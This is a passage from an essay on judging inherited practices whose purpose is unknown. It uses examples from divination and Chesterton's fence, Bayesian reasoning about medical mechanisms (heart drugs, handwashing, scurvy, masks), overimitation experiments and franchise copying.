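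Now suppose the diviners are all guessing, and she consults 20 different ones, of whom 10 are right. Her confidence should fall to 61%. But if she hears about these cases from neighbours who mention all 10 successes and only 5 of the failures, it should rise to 95%. In both cases, she has reasoned correctly from the evidence that reached her.

Failures can still destroy a belief if they are clear enough. Hong gives the example of the Millerites, a religious movement in nineteenth-century America whose followers expected the world to end on a particular date. Many left when it didn't, although some reinterpreted the prophecy and later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church. A tradition that has survived many clear and public tests therefore deserves more trust than one that makes vague promises or whose followers can always blame somebody for its failures.

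### Cures that spread because they fail

A useless remedy can also have an advantage over a good one. In a model that Mark Tanaka, Jeremy Kendal and Kevin Laland published in 2009, such a remedy can spread because the sick keep using it for longer, which gives others more chances to see and copy it.

Suppose 100 people use a herb that cures a rash in two days, and another 100 use a herb that does nothing, so their rash takes ten days to clear up by itself. For every 20 of these people using a herb, one new person takes it up each day. The good herb gains 10 users and the useless one gains 50. Even if 40 people then give up the useless herb and only 5 give up the good one, the useless herb ends up with 110 users and the good one with 105. This happens only if people copy what they see the sick doing without waiting to see who gets better.

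Even a practice that appears independently in many places may be useless. If bakers in separate towns were all trying to burn fewer trays and settled on the same loading order, that is good evidence that the order works. But *A Deceptive Curing Practice in Hunter–Gatherer Societies* (2022) describes a trick that unconnected hunter-gatherers have used on every continent where they live. A healer pretends to pull a pebble or an insect out of a sick person and claims that it caused the illness. Separate groups may have arrived at the trick because it impresses patients everywhere, so finding it in many places is not evidence that it cures them.

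Sometimes a practice survives because it benefits whoever controls it, which gives nobody else a reason to trust it. In ancient China, reading the stars was useful to emperors in this way. Mars appearing close to the star Antares was a terrible omen for the ruler, but he could pass the blame to a minister. Hong describes how an emperor forced his chancellor to commit suicide in 7 BCE over a sighting that somebody had fabricated. Modern calculations show that Mars couldn't have been close to Antares at the time.

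### Bones, caribou and birds

Henrich argues that some divination works, though not in the way its users think. To decide where to hunt caribou, the Naskapi of Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map. Henrich thinks this may have helped them by making their choices random.

The argument comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose there are two valleys, and the caribou learn to avoid whichever one the hunters prefer. If the hunters go north 70% of the time, the herd moves south, and they meet it only 30% of the time. If they toss a coin, they meet it half the time wherever it goes. But people are bad at being random without help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a simple program to guess which of two keys a student would press next, and it was right about 70% of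 the time.

The argument fails if the caribou don't learn the hunters' habits. If they stay where the food is, and a herd seen yesterday has an 80% chance of still being there, following the bone instead of the sighting reduces the hunters' chance of finding the herd to 50%. Henrich supports his explanation with game theory, not with a count of caribou killed by hunters who did and didn't follow the bone.

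People must also go where the cracks point. Hong documents many cultures in which people repeat a divination to confirm the answer. If the Naskapi had burned a second bone whenever the first pointed away from their favourite valley, they would have gone to that valley 75% of the time, and caribou could have learned to avoid them.

Hong also thinks divination can have useful side effects, but that these usually depend on people believing its answers. A general can't encourage his soldiers with a good omen unless they think omens mean something. A hunter who thought of the bone as a coin toss would have little reason to obey it if a neighbour had just seen caribou somewhere else. So even if randomness helped the Naskapi, we still need to explain why they believed in the bone. Henrich would answer that hunters who followed it caught more and others copied them, but this again needs evidence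 about the catch.

He has better evidence for a similar practice among the Kantu of Borneo, who choose where to plant rice by the species, position and calls of birds. Without augury, Kantu farmers tend to think that recently flooded land is safe for a while, and to crowd into areas where a neighbour had a good harvest. Following the birds scatters their plots, so one flood is less likely to ruin everyone. This kind of augury seems to have spread since rice arrived in the seventeenth century. It is missing or less developed among local foragers, recent adopters of rice, and farmers in the north who irrigate their fields.

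Bird augury is found roughly where one would expect if it helped. But it could also have spread because people learned it and rice farming from the same neighbours, and recent adopters have had less time to pick up both. Comparing the harvests of farmers who follow the birds closely with those of farmers who often ignore them would help separate the two explanations.

### Chesterton's fence

In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to come back when he knows what the fence is for. Chesterton's fence is now the name for the rule that one should learn a practice's purpose before removing it.

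Someone who doesn't know the purpose of an old practice can reasonably keep it on weaker evidence than they would need to adopt it. The new baker needed a chance of more than 2.5% that the odd loading order would help, mostly because it would take two hours to learn. If she has already learned it and it takes no longer than the ordinary order, that threshold falls to 0.5%. After years of use, she would also know that it doesn't often disrupt her mornings, which she couldn't know about a new order.

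Other habits may have come to depend on the old one, so removing it can cause unexpected trouble. It may also be hard to bring back. Henrich tells of an Aboriginal community in Australia that faced a massive drought. Only the oldest man, Paralji, had lived through the previous one and remembered where his elders had told him to find the last waterholes. In most years this knowledge would have seemed useless, but if it had been lost, nobody could have recovered it in the year they needed it.

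These advantages don't offset the continuing effort a practice requires. The Tukanoan women have already learned to process manioc, but they still spend a quarter of every day on it, so the practice has to keep providing benefits that justify that time.

Finding a purpose for a tradition doesn't make it safe to drop either. Someone builds a fence for a reason, but a tradition can help people in a way that nobody intended. Suppose a Tukanoan cook asks why she rests her dough and correctly learns that it makes the bread sour. She has passed Chesterton's test, but if she then bakes the dough at once and adds lime juice for the taste, she may leave in cyanide that resting would have removed.

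A useless practice raises the opposite problem, because it has no purpose to find. Nobody will discover what pointing the handle of the mixing bowl at the door is for, so a strict follower of the rule would have to keep doing it forever. It is more useful to ask why the habit has lasted. If bakers keep it only because their teachers did, and would have kept it whether or not it worked, its age is no reason to continue.

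Keeping a practice can also do harm. A doctor in the area where Hong and Henrich worked told them that the main goal of local health education was to persuade people to go to the hospital first. Families often try traditional healing first, and by the time they reach a doctor, a case of appendicitis may have become acute. Families can go to the hospital first and still consult the diviner afterwards, without having to settle what divination is for.

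## Weighing a mechanism that is plausible but untested

Suppose a flour salesman tells the new baker to put a pan of water in the oven with her loaves. He has never tried it and doesn't know anyone who has, but he thinks the steam will keep the crust soft for longer, so the loaf can rise further before it sets. This suspected mechanism is the only support for his advice, which has no record of success or tradition behind it.

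That already puts the pan ahead of the mixing bowl's handle, because the salesman's reason favours a wet oven over a dry one.

To judge how likely the reason is to be right, she can break it into steps. She might give the pan an 80% chance of making enough steam in the first few minutes, that steam an 80% chance of keeping the crust soft, and a soft crust a 50% chance of giving her a bigger loaf. The chance that the whole story is right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though every extra step that has to hold makes it less likely to be true.

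Her chance of better bread is a different number, because it depends on the combined effect of everything the pan does, and the salesman has described only one effect. The pan might also help in some way he hasn't thought of, or it might cool the oven and leave the loaves pale.

### Explaining a result before and after seeing it

A reason usually deserves more weight if somebody gave it before the results came in. In the 2020 trials of the Oxford–AstraZeneca covid vaccine, for example, two ways of measuring the vaccine's concentration disagreed, and the researchers chose the dose using the one that later proved less accurate. Some British volunteers therefore got about half the planned first dose, followed later by a full one. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*, the first analysis of the results, reports that the vaccine cut symptomatic covid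 by 90% in this group, compared with 62% in people who had two full doses. The 90% figure is based on 3 cases among 1,367 vaccinated volunteers and 30 among 1,374 controls.

Before the results came in, there was some concern that the half dose would work less well. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the result should have changed anyone's mind. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

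Suppose someone thought there was a 5% chance that starting with a half dose is better. Suppose a trial would show an advantage 90% of the time if the half dose is better and 10% of the time if it isn't. Among 1,000 claims with the same 5% chance of being true, 50 would be true, and trials would support 45 of them. Trials would also support 95 of the 950 false claims. So 45 of the 140 supported claims, or 32%, would be true.

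The vaccine uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry its genetic material. The researchers suggested several possible explanations for the result, including that a smaller first dose might provoke less immunity to the carrier virus, so the second dose would work better. But experts who already know a result can nearly always find a plausible explanation for it. If they would find one 99% of the time for a real effect and 90% of the time for a false one, having an explanation raises the chance that the effect is real only from 32% to 34%.

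Proposing the explanation before the trial would have been much harder. Suppose experts would have proposed one in advance for half of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones. The same trial result would then have raised the chance that the claim was true to about 83%.

| Evidence | True claims left | False claims left | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Trial result only | 45 | 95 | 32% |
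| Trial result, explained afterwards | 44.6 | 85.5 | 34% |
| Trial result, explained beforehand | 22.5 | 4.75 | 83% |

The numbers are invented. The support an explanation gives depends on how much easier it is to come up with when the effect is real, not on its date in itself. If some experts had published reasons to expect a better result from the half dose and others a worse one, somebody would have been right whatever happened, so the correct prediction would deserve little credit. An explanation thought up after the result can also gain support by predicting something nobody has checked yet.

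A duller explanation for the vaccine result, the gap between doses, did better in this way. Over half of the people who started with a half dose had waited at least 12 weeks for their second dose, while most of the Brazilian volunteers, who all had full doses, got theirs within six weeks. *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose* (Voysey, Costa Clemens and colleagues, 2021) included more cases. It reported 81% efficacy both for people who started with a half dose and for people who had two full doses at least 12 weeks apart. For full doses less than six weeks apart, efficacy was 55%.

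Voysey and colleagues concluded that a longer wait between doses might partly account for the half dose's apparent advantage. They had not assigned the waiting times at random and chose this analysis after the trials began, so the explanation could be just a guess. But people aged 18 to 55 who waited at least 12 weeks had more than twice the antibodies of those who waited less than six, and researchers had seen stronger responses after longer gaps with vaccines for influenza, Ebola and malaria. A later Brazilian trial, *Effectiveness, safety, and immunogenicity of half dose ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 COVID-19 Vaccine*, found that people given half doses caught covid about as often as people given full ones. Half doses might therefore let a scarce supply cover more people, though the trial wasn't randomised and gives no sign that half doses are much better.

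### Heart drugs that did what doctors wanted

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospital staff began watching for these beats in the late 1960s, when they first had continuous heart monitors. Doctors thought the beats could lead to fatal chaotic rhythms, so for two decades they gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats, without evidence that this saved lives.

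The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea on 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Its organisers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to stay on the drug (encainide or flecainide) or take a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

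That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythms, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of such a death at 3.6 times higher on the drugs. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early. They could not explain how the drugs had killed people, and the patients' other symptoms had given no warning, since non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups.

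The doctors reasoned that the drugs would suppress the extra beats and that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. They could see the drugs suppress the beats within days, which seems to have made them more confident that the drugs would also prevent deaths. When a patient died months later, the original heart attack was enough to explain the death. Similarly, a baker could see steam come out of the oven without learning whether the pan of water had helped.

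Doctors still take this kind of risk. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, largely because it cleared a protein from the brain that many researchers blamed for the disease. The evidence that it helped patients was weak, and its maker later discontinued the drug.

### Cures that came before their explanations

If doctors had waited for a good explanation before accepting any treatment, they would have avoided some disasters but missed some excellent treatments. In the 1840s, women giving birth at the Vienna General Hospital begged to be admitted to its Second maternity clinic rather than its First. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* gives the death rate from childbed fever as 10% in the First Clinic and under 4% in the Second.

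Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, noticed that the First Clinic's doctors and students often came straight from dissecting corpses, while midwives ran the Second. He concluded that they carried something deadly on their hands and had them wash in a chlorine solution. Deaths in the First Clinic fell to about the level of the Second. But many doctors rejected his conclusion because nobody yet had a germ theory of disease, and invisible particles that survived soap and water sounded absurd.

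A sceptical doctor could have kept most of his doubts and still washed his hands. Suppose he gave the idea a 1% chance and thought the fall in deaths was 20 times more likely if washing worked than if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, his belief should have risen to about 17%. He would still have thought that washing probably did nothing, but it took only a minute and might save women's lives, so a 17% chance was far more than he needed to justify doing it.

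General anaesthesia met less resistance. Surgeons have used it since the 1840s, though Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, wrote that its mechanism was still not well understood. He added that people took aspirin for a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Surgeons could see an anaesthetic work within minutes, because patients who would have screamed lay still and later woke up. The heart drugs also had a quick and visible effect, but only on the heart trace, which patients don't value for its own sake.

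### How the British navy lost a cure for scurvy

A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people use it to change a practice that works. Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, killed sailors on long voyages for centuries. A surgeon of the East India Company recommended lemon juice for it in 1617. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six remedies to 12 sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy did not start issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet until 1795, and scurvy then became rare on its ships.

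Nobody knew about vitamins, and many people credited the juice's acidity. If they were right, any sour fruit would work, so the navy had little reason to hesitate when it switched to West Indian limes in the nineteenth century. The lime juice it issued contained very little vitamin C. Steamships had shortened most voyages by then, so few sailors went without fresh food long enough to get scurvy, and the mistake went unnoticed for years.

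Polar explorers were away long enough to develop scurvy, and some did despite taking their lime juice. Many doctors decided that citrus had never been the cure and that scurvy came from badly preserved meat, rather than asking whether limes were as good as lemons. Robert Falcon Scott's men went to the Antarctic in 1901 with this theory, and several got scurvy. Soldiers at Gallipoli were still getting it in 1915.

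The theories made the switch from lemons to limes look safe, and made its failure look like evidence against citrus. They also limited what people thought to test, as the half-right theories about wheels did for the students in Lille. An officer who insisted on lemons because the navy had always used them would have protected his crew better than the doctors did.

But people can also find a good treatment through a wrong theory. In the 1880s a Japanese naval doctor, Takaki Kanehiro, decided that beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart, came from too little nitrogen in the diet. The real cause is a lack of vitamin B1, but the new diet he gave sailors because of his theory happened to supply the vitamin, and the disease almost disappeared from the navy. The navy acted on these results, but army doctors, who wrongly thought beriberi was an infection, explained them away, for example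 by saying that ships were easier to keep clean. The army then lost many men to beriberi in its war with Russia in 1904 and 1905.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers disagree about how much weight such cases should carry. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that scientists can establish that one thing causes another only if they have evidence that the two are correlated and that some mechanism connects them. Without evidence of a mechanism, they might conclude that storks bring babies, because there are more births in areas with more storks.

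Russo and Williamson pointed out that doctors had not fully accepted Semmelweis's findings, or the link between smoking and lung cancer, until somebody established a mechanism. Howick draws the opposite lesson from these cases. He argues that the doctors were wrong to wait, and that many people died in the meantime. He also argues that having both a mechanism and observed results doesn't guarantee the right answer. Doctors who bled their patients had a theory of the body's fluids and had seen patients recover afterwards.

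Hormone replacement therapy is a more recent example. Doctors knew that oestrogen improved blood fats, and studies of thousands of women found fewer deaths among those who took it. Then a large randomised trial suggested that the hormones increased heart disease and strokes. The earlier studies had already given a reason for doubt, because women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones are unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers now think the treatment may help women in their fifties and harm older ones, but Howick notes that many others doubt this.

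Williamson replied to Howick that his own thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is, and that a good randomised trial can provide this evidence. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, defends this version. Howick had already objected that if a trial can supply both kinds of evidence, a good trial is enough by itself.

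On this reading, the thesis no longer counts against copying anaesthesia or any other practice with a strong record. It matters more for practices with weak evidence. Jones and colleagues argue that studies of mechanisms and comparisons between groups tend to go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between several studies of one kind. They praise the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which can classify a substance as a cause of cancer when the evidence from humans is limited but the evidence from animals and mechanisms is strong. The agency will also do so on sufficient human evidence alone, so it doesn't always require evidence about mechanisms.

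An impossible-sounding mechanism can also be a good reason to doubt a result. In a trial published in 2001, a researcher had someone pray for a random half of 3,393 hospital patients, four to ten years after their stay. The patients in the prayed-for half had left hospital sooner. Howick thinks readers can dismiss this without discussing mechanisms, because the difference was tiny and the researcher may have looked at many outcomes before finding one that differed. Those criticisms are fair, but most readers will have rejected the result before reading the methods, and Bayes' rule supports those readers. If someone thinks there is a one in a million chance that prayer can affect the past, a result that is 100 times more likely if it can than if it can't raises that chance only to about one in 10,000.

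### When a mechanism is evidence enough

Howick would accept an argument from mechanisms that a medical treatment works, even without a trial of its final result, on two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and know how each behaves when someone interferes with it. Second, they must allow for mechanisms in the body being complicated and working only some of the time.

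Howick's example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Anyone with a basic knowledge of breathing could conclude that shrinking the goitre would help a patient breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients did breathe more easily after the treatment. Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical when the answer was so clear.

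The example shows how much evidence his conditions require. Researchers had already learned from comparing patients that the treatment shrank the goitre and did little harm, so only the simplest step was left to reasoning. Howick also mentions in a footnote that radiotherapy makes the thyroid swell before it shrinks. Someone who reasoned only from the goitre's final size would miss the danger that this swelling poses to a patient whose windpipe is already narrow.

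Few treatments come close to meeting these conditions. Howick describes a chart of metabolism with 49 explanatory notes, including one about two reactions whose order is still unknown. Other researchers have listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they treat. The new baker's task is easier because she can check the steam, the crust and the size of the loaf separately in one morning.

### Masks in the spring of 2020

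Governments could not check so easily in early 2020. *Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage* (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020) describes how the World Health Organization and officials in the United States and Canada first discouraged healthy people from wearing masks. On 3 April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed course and recommended cloth face coverings in public. Six days later, *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) argued that other governments should do the same without waiting for trials.

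They admitted that the existing trials were inconclusive. Ten trials of masks against influenza, combined, pointed to 22% fewer infections, but the results were compatible with anything from 49% fewer to 20% more. Their case therefore rested mainly on a plausible mechanism. In laboratory experiments, the virus survived in the air for hours and surgical masks seemed to block particles of this kind. People could pass it on for more than two days before they felt ill, so keeping the sick at home would not be enough.

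They also pointed out that even a weak effect could matter, because infections multiply. Suppose 100 people are infected and each infects 1.2 others on average. The tenth round of infections would then contain about 620 people, or about 216 if masks cut the spread by a tenth. The break-even probability for something as cheap as a mask could therefore be very low.

Greenhalgh and colleagues compared masks to parachutes, which nobody tests in randomised trials. The comparison makes the case for masks look stronger than it was, because a parachute's effect is obvious, while the hoped-for benefit of masks was small enough to go unnoticed among the other things that affect an epidemic. They also recommended cloth masks until surgical ones were plentiful, and they knew of no trial of cloth masks in the general public.

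*Face coverings for the public* (Greenhalgh, 2020) lists the objections that Martin, Hanna and Dingwall (2020) made in a reply in the same journal and in a longer paper. The critics thought the evidence was very weak, and said that policymakers normally use the precautionary principle to hold back new measures, not to introduce them. They warned that people might wear masks badly, wash their hands less because they felt safe, or buy up masks that hospitals needed, and that governments might use masks as an excuse to reopen unsafe workplaces. Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19*, also warned of side effects.

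Most of these objections propose other mechanisms, by which masks might do harm. The critics were right to look for them, which doctors had failed to do with the heart drugs. But these mechanisms were as untested as the benefit, and Greenhalgh had some evidence against one of them. In two surveys in Hong Kong, people who wore masks reported more handwashing and distancing. She accepted that hospitals might run short of masks, but thought the public could avoid this problem by wearing cloth coverings.

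Her main reply was that the critics were looking at the wrong trials. Nearly all of those trials had tested whether a mask protects its wearer, and she wanted to know whether it protects everyone else by catching droplets as they leave the mouth. A cloth too coarse to stop the finest particles might still catch those droplets. So the trials offered little evidence for or against her proposal.

She sometimes claimed more than this argument supports. She cited a model in which the epidemic shrinks if 60% of people wear masks that are 60% effective, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. With her starting figure of 2.4 infections per case, masks that only caught outgoing virus would reduce the number to about 1.5, and the epidemic would keep growing. The number falls just below 1 only if the masks also block 60% of the virus the wearer would breathe in, and she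 had set aside protection of the wearer as a separate question. She also noted that infections later fell in every country that adopted masks. But governments often brought in other measures at the same time, and many acted when infections were at their worst and might soon have fallen anyway.

### What later studies of masks found

Later trials did not settle the matter. Jones and colleagues describe an influential review of 18 randomised trials by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It concluded that masks make little or no difference to the spread of the virus. Most of the trials took place outside the covid pandemic and tested whether masks protect the wearer, and the reviewers rated only one at low risk of bias in every respect. Jones and colleagues therefore call the result inconclusive. Another review, of four trials and 71 observational studies, found that masks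 do reduce transmission, but most of the observational studies had serious flaws, largely because they didn't separate the effect of masks from that of other measures.

Two of the co-authors, Trofimov and Williamson, had earlier combined studies of many kinds and judged that laws requiring masks reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths. In one study they used, people in places with a local mandate were three times as likely to wear a mask. They argue that the studies have different weaknesses, so shared errors are unlikely to explain why most of them agree. That argument is less convincing where the weaknesses overlap. If governments tended to require masks and close bars in the same month, the effect of the closures could look like an effect of masks in comparisons both across 50 American states and across 188 countries. Trofimov and Williamson also say their evaluation is meant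 to demonstrate a method, and they did not search systematically for every relevant study.

The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit from masks but doesn't establish its size. People who supported masks in April 2020 because they were cheap and might help have little reason to regret it, while those who expected masks to end the epidemic, or were sure masks would make people careless, have more reason to reconsider their views.

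## Deciding whether to copy the whole practice or only parts

Suppose the new baker admires the rye loaf of an old baker who is about to retire. He shows her his ten-step method, which includes warming the flour, always stirring in the same direction, and covering the bowl with a wet cloth, but he can't tell her which steps matter. She is sure she wants to make the loaf, but she has to decide whether to copy all ten steps or only the ones that look useful.

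### Ten steps of unknown value

Suppose each of the ten steps takes her 1 unit of effort, and a good batch is worth 100 units to her. She thinks each step has an independent 10% chance of being essential, meaning the batch fails without it. For simplicity, assume the batch always succeeds if she does all ten.

Copying everything is then worth 100 − 10 = 90. If she drops one step, she saves 1 and loses 10 on average. If she drops five, the batch succeeds only if all five were useless, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. She saves 5 and loses about 41 on average.

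| Steps dropped | Effort saved | Chance of a good batch | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 81 |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 54 |
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 35 |

On average, only one of the ten steps is essential, so she should expect nine to be wasted effort. She should still do all ten, because she doesn't know which steps are essential.

A step is worth dropping only if its chance of being essential is below its break-even probability, which is its cost divided by the value of success. Here that is 1%. A step that cost 15 would be worth dropping even if it had a 10% chance of being essential. The threshold also rises if she doubts the whole method. If all ten steps together had only a 50% chance of working for her, an essential step would be worth half as much, and she could drop any step with less than a 2% chance of being essential.

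A little knowledge of causes helps a person judge each step separately. If a baker copying a ten-step recipe learns enough about dough to put the chance that the direction of stirring matters at one in a thousand, she can stir however she likes and keep the other nine steps.

### Finding useless steps by leaving them out

These sums cover a single batch. Suppose instead she bakes the loaf 300 times a year and can always tell the same day whether a batch has failed. Leaving out one step once saves her 1 and loses her 10 on average, so the test has an expected net loss of 9. But there is a 90% chance that the step is useless, in which case she saves 1 on every later batch. On average, these savings make up for this loss after ten more batches and leave her about 260 ahead over the year.

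She risks even less if a batch is 100 loaves and she can leave the step out for just one of them. If the test fails, she loses one loaf instead of 100. Her average loss per test is 0.1 loaves, which she recovers with the next batch.

When feedback is easy to get, it is therefore reasonable to copy everything first and cut steps later. This doesn't help if the feedback is about the wrong result, as when a Tukanoan cook judges her manioc bread by its taste rather than its safety.

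Steps can also back each other up. Suppose the old baker covers his bowl with a wet cloth and a lid, and either would stop the dough from drying out. If she leaves out only the cloth, then only the lid, each will seem useless, but if she then drops both, the dough will dry out. She can avoid this by continuing to leave out any step that seemed useless while she tests the next one.

### Children who kept the useless steps

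People often copy steps that they can see do nothing towards the result, which psychologists call overimitation. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared young chimpanzees with children to see which would overimitate.

Researchers showed 12 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda how to get food out of a box with a metal rod. The demonstrator first knocked a bolt on top of the box, removed it and pushed the rod into the hole underneath, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the food.

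Six of the chimpanzees started with an opaque box that hid what the rod did inside. They made a median of 59% of their insertions into the useless top hole. When they switched to a transparent box and could see the barrier, the median fell to 6%. The other six started with the transparent box and mostly ignored the top hole, even after they switched to the opaque one.

The chimpanzees' behavior roughly matches the best policy in the ten-step calculations. They copied a step while it might have mattered and dropped it once they could see that it didn't. Those that started with the transparent box acted as if the opaque one worked the same way, which it did.

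Horner and Whiten then tested 16 children aged three and four from Scottish nurseries, with a sticker as the prize. With the transparent box, the children still made at least three quarters of their insertions into the top hole. Because children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying, she told these children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. A hidden camera showed that they copied the useless steps anyway. They typically even put the bolt and door back before calling her.

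The experiment was small, and the demonstrator was human for both the children and the chimpanzees, which may have made the children keener to copy. But adults overimitate too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, 84 of 100 people performed at least some useless steps after seeing them demonstrated, compared with 18 of 121 who hadn't seen a demonstration. None of them knew they were in an experiment, and adults copied about as much as children.

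### Whether the children were being unreasonable

Psychologists disagree about why people do this, and each explanation gives a different verdict on the children.

Children may copy useless steps automatically because they misunderstand what the steps do, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the causal confusion account. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* mentions an experiment that fits this account. Children copied less when the useless and useful steps involved different tools, such as a string for circling a bottle and a pipe-cleaner for hooking the prize out of it. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used the same rod in both holes, which could have made the top hole look useful.

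If this is the explanation, the children acted sensibly on a false belief. They gave too much weight to the adult's behaviour and too little to a barrier they could see. But the extra steps took only a few seconds, so a slight suspicion that they mattered was reason enough to do them. An adult who repeats an odd action on purpose often does have a reason. Horner and Whiten cite another experiment in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after the useless action, and three-year-olds left it out.

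*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. Confusion can't easily explain this, because adults should understand boxes better than four-year-olds do.

Another possibility is that children take the demonstration as a social norm, like table manners. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that researchers have concentrated on tools and neglected the role of imitation in such customs. It mentions a three-year-old who twisted a non-functional pin 161 times after a demonstration. If the children thought they were learning a custom, knocking on the bolt was part of what they were trying to do, so it makes little sense to call it inefficient. They would be mistaken only if there was no such custom, and the children in the pilot had some reason to think there was.

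Children may also copy for affiliation, to please the demonstrator or be like them. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which left little room for confusion about causes. Copying increased with age, and the older children copied a live demonstrator more than one on video. But they also copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, which is odd if they were trying to bond. If children copy for affiliation, wasting a few seconds is worthwhile because it helps them be liked, but only if someone will know they did it. The children in Scotland copied when they were alone, so affiliation can't fully explain their behavior unless they copied out of habit or expected someone to find out.

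In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues tried to train children out of overimitation. Training like this can't easily show why children overimitate. A child who learns to point out useless steps but still copies them might partly believe they are needed, or might know they are useless and copy them for social reasons.

All three motives could affect the new baker too. If her employer likes the mixing bowl's handle to point at the door, she can reasonably turn it that way to keep him happy. She would be making a mistake only if she later opened her own shop and taught her staff the habit as a way to make better bread.

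### Steps that only work together

In the ten-step sums, each step either matters or doesn't, regardless of the others. Real steps often depend on each other, so copying some of them can be worse than copying none. Suppose the old baker uses a hotter oven than she does and takes the loaves out sooner. If she copies both habits, she gets a better crust. Copying only the heat burns the bread, and copying only the timing leaves it underbaked.

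Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, studied this with five simulated firms, each with 12 practices that could be set in one of two ways. A firm changed one practice at a time until no single change helped, then copied a fixed number of randomly chosen practices from the best performer. It then resumed making single changes. All five firms were in identical circumstances, so anything that worked for one would have worked for the others.

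When the payoff of each practice depended on ten others, firms that copied three practices did worse after ten rounds than firms that copied none, and firms that copied ten did best. Practices copied in small numbers clashed with the firm's own, whereas a large block included most of the practices it depended on.

After 100 rounds, the firms that copied a middling number of practices were ahead. The clashes had pushed them out of their old routines, and while repairing the damage they sometimes found a better combination than any firm had used before. Firms that copied everything only matched the best performer.

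So partial copying can be a good way to explore for a firm that can survive a long run of poor results. A small bakery could go bankrupt while searching, a risk the simulated firms did not face.

### Franchises that kept to the plan

Companies face the same problem when they try to repeat a success abroad. *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2006) reports a field study of a franchise, a business that sells others the right to copy it. Early adaptation stalled the network's growth in the new country, while close copying led to very rapid growth. Many managers assume instead that they should adapt a practice to the new country as soon as possible.

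Their follow-up, *Growing through copying* (2008), covered 23 countries. The franchise was Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of shops offering services such as shipping and printing. It sold "master licensees" the right to build a network of shops in a country and gave them a 52-week plan with 335 steps. Jensen told BYU News, in *When innovation hurts*, that "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important".

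The average licensee followed about half of the plan. Those who followed 33 more steps had about 20 more shops after eight years, and the study estimated that following the whole plan would have added 163 shops. If every step added the same number, the whole plan would have added only about 100. Perhaps the steps reinforced each other, or perhaps the higher estimate is due more to the statistical model than to how the shops actually grew.

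The Austrian licensee thought the market was too different from the American one and recruited better-educated shop owners who could innovate. These owners expected higher returns than the shops provided, and growth slowed as fewer people applied. The Canadian licensee also doubted the American plan but followed it exactly for four years before changing anything, and Canada became the company's second-largest network.

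These two stories can't show that copying made the difference, since Canada may have suited an American business better than Austria did. The wider comparison can't show it either, because licensees who follow 300 instructions may be more diligent or have more money than those who follow 100, and might have opened more shops with any plan. Still, Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, studied 122 transfers of practices within companies and found that adaptation made transfers across borders harder, though they had expected the opposite.

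The advantage of close copying also faded after about eight years, and adapting to the local market then mattered more. Mail Boxes Etc. now tells prospective licensees in *Why become a Master Licensee* that they will adapt its concept to local conditions.

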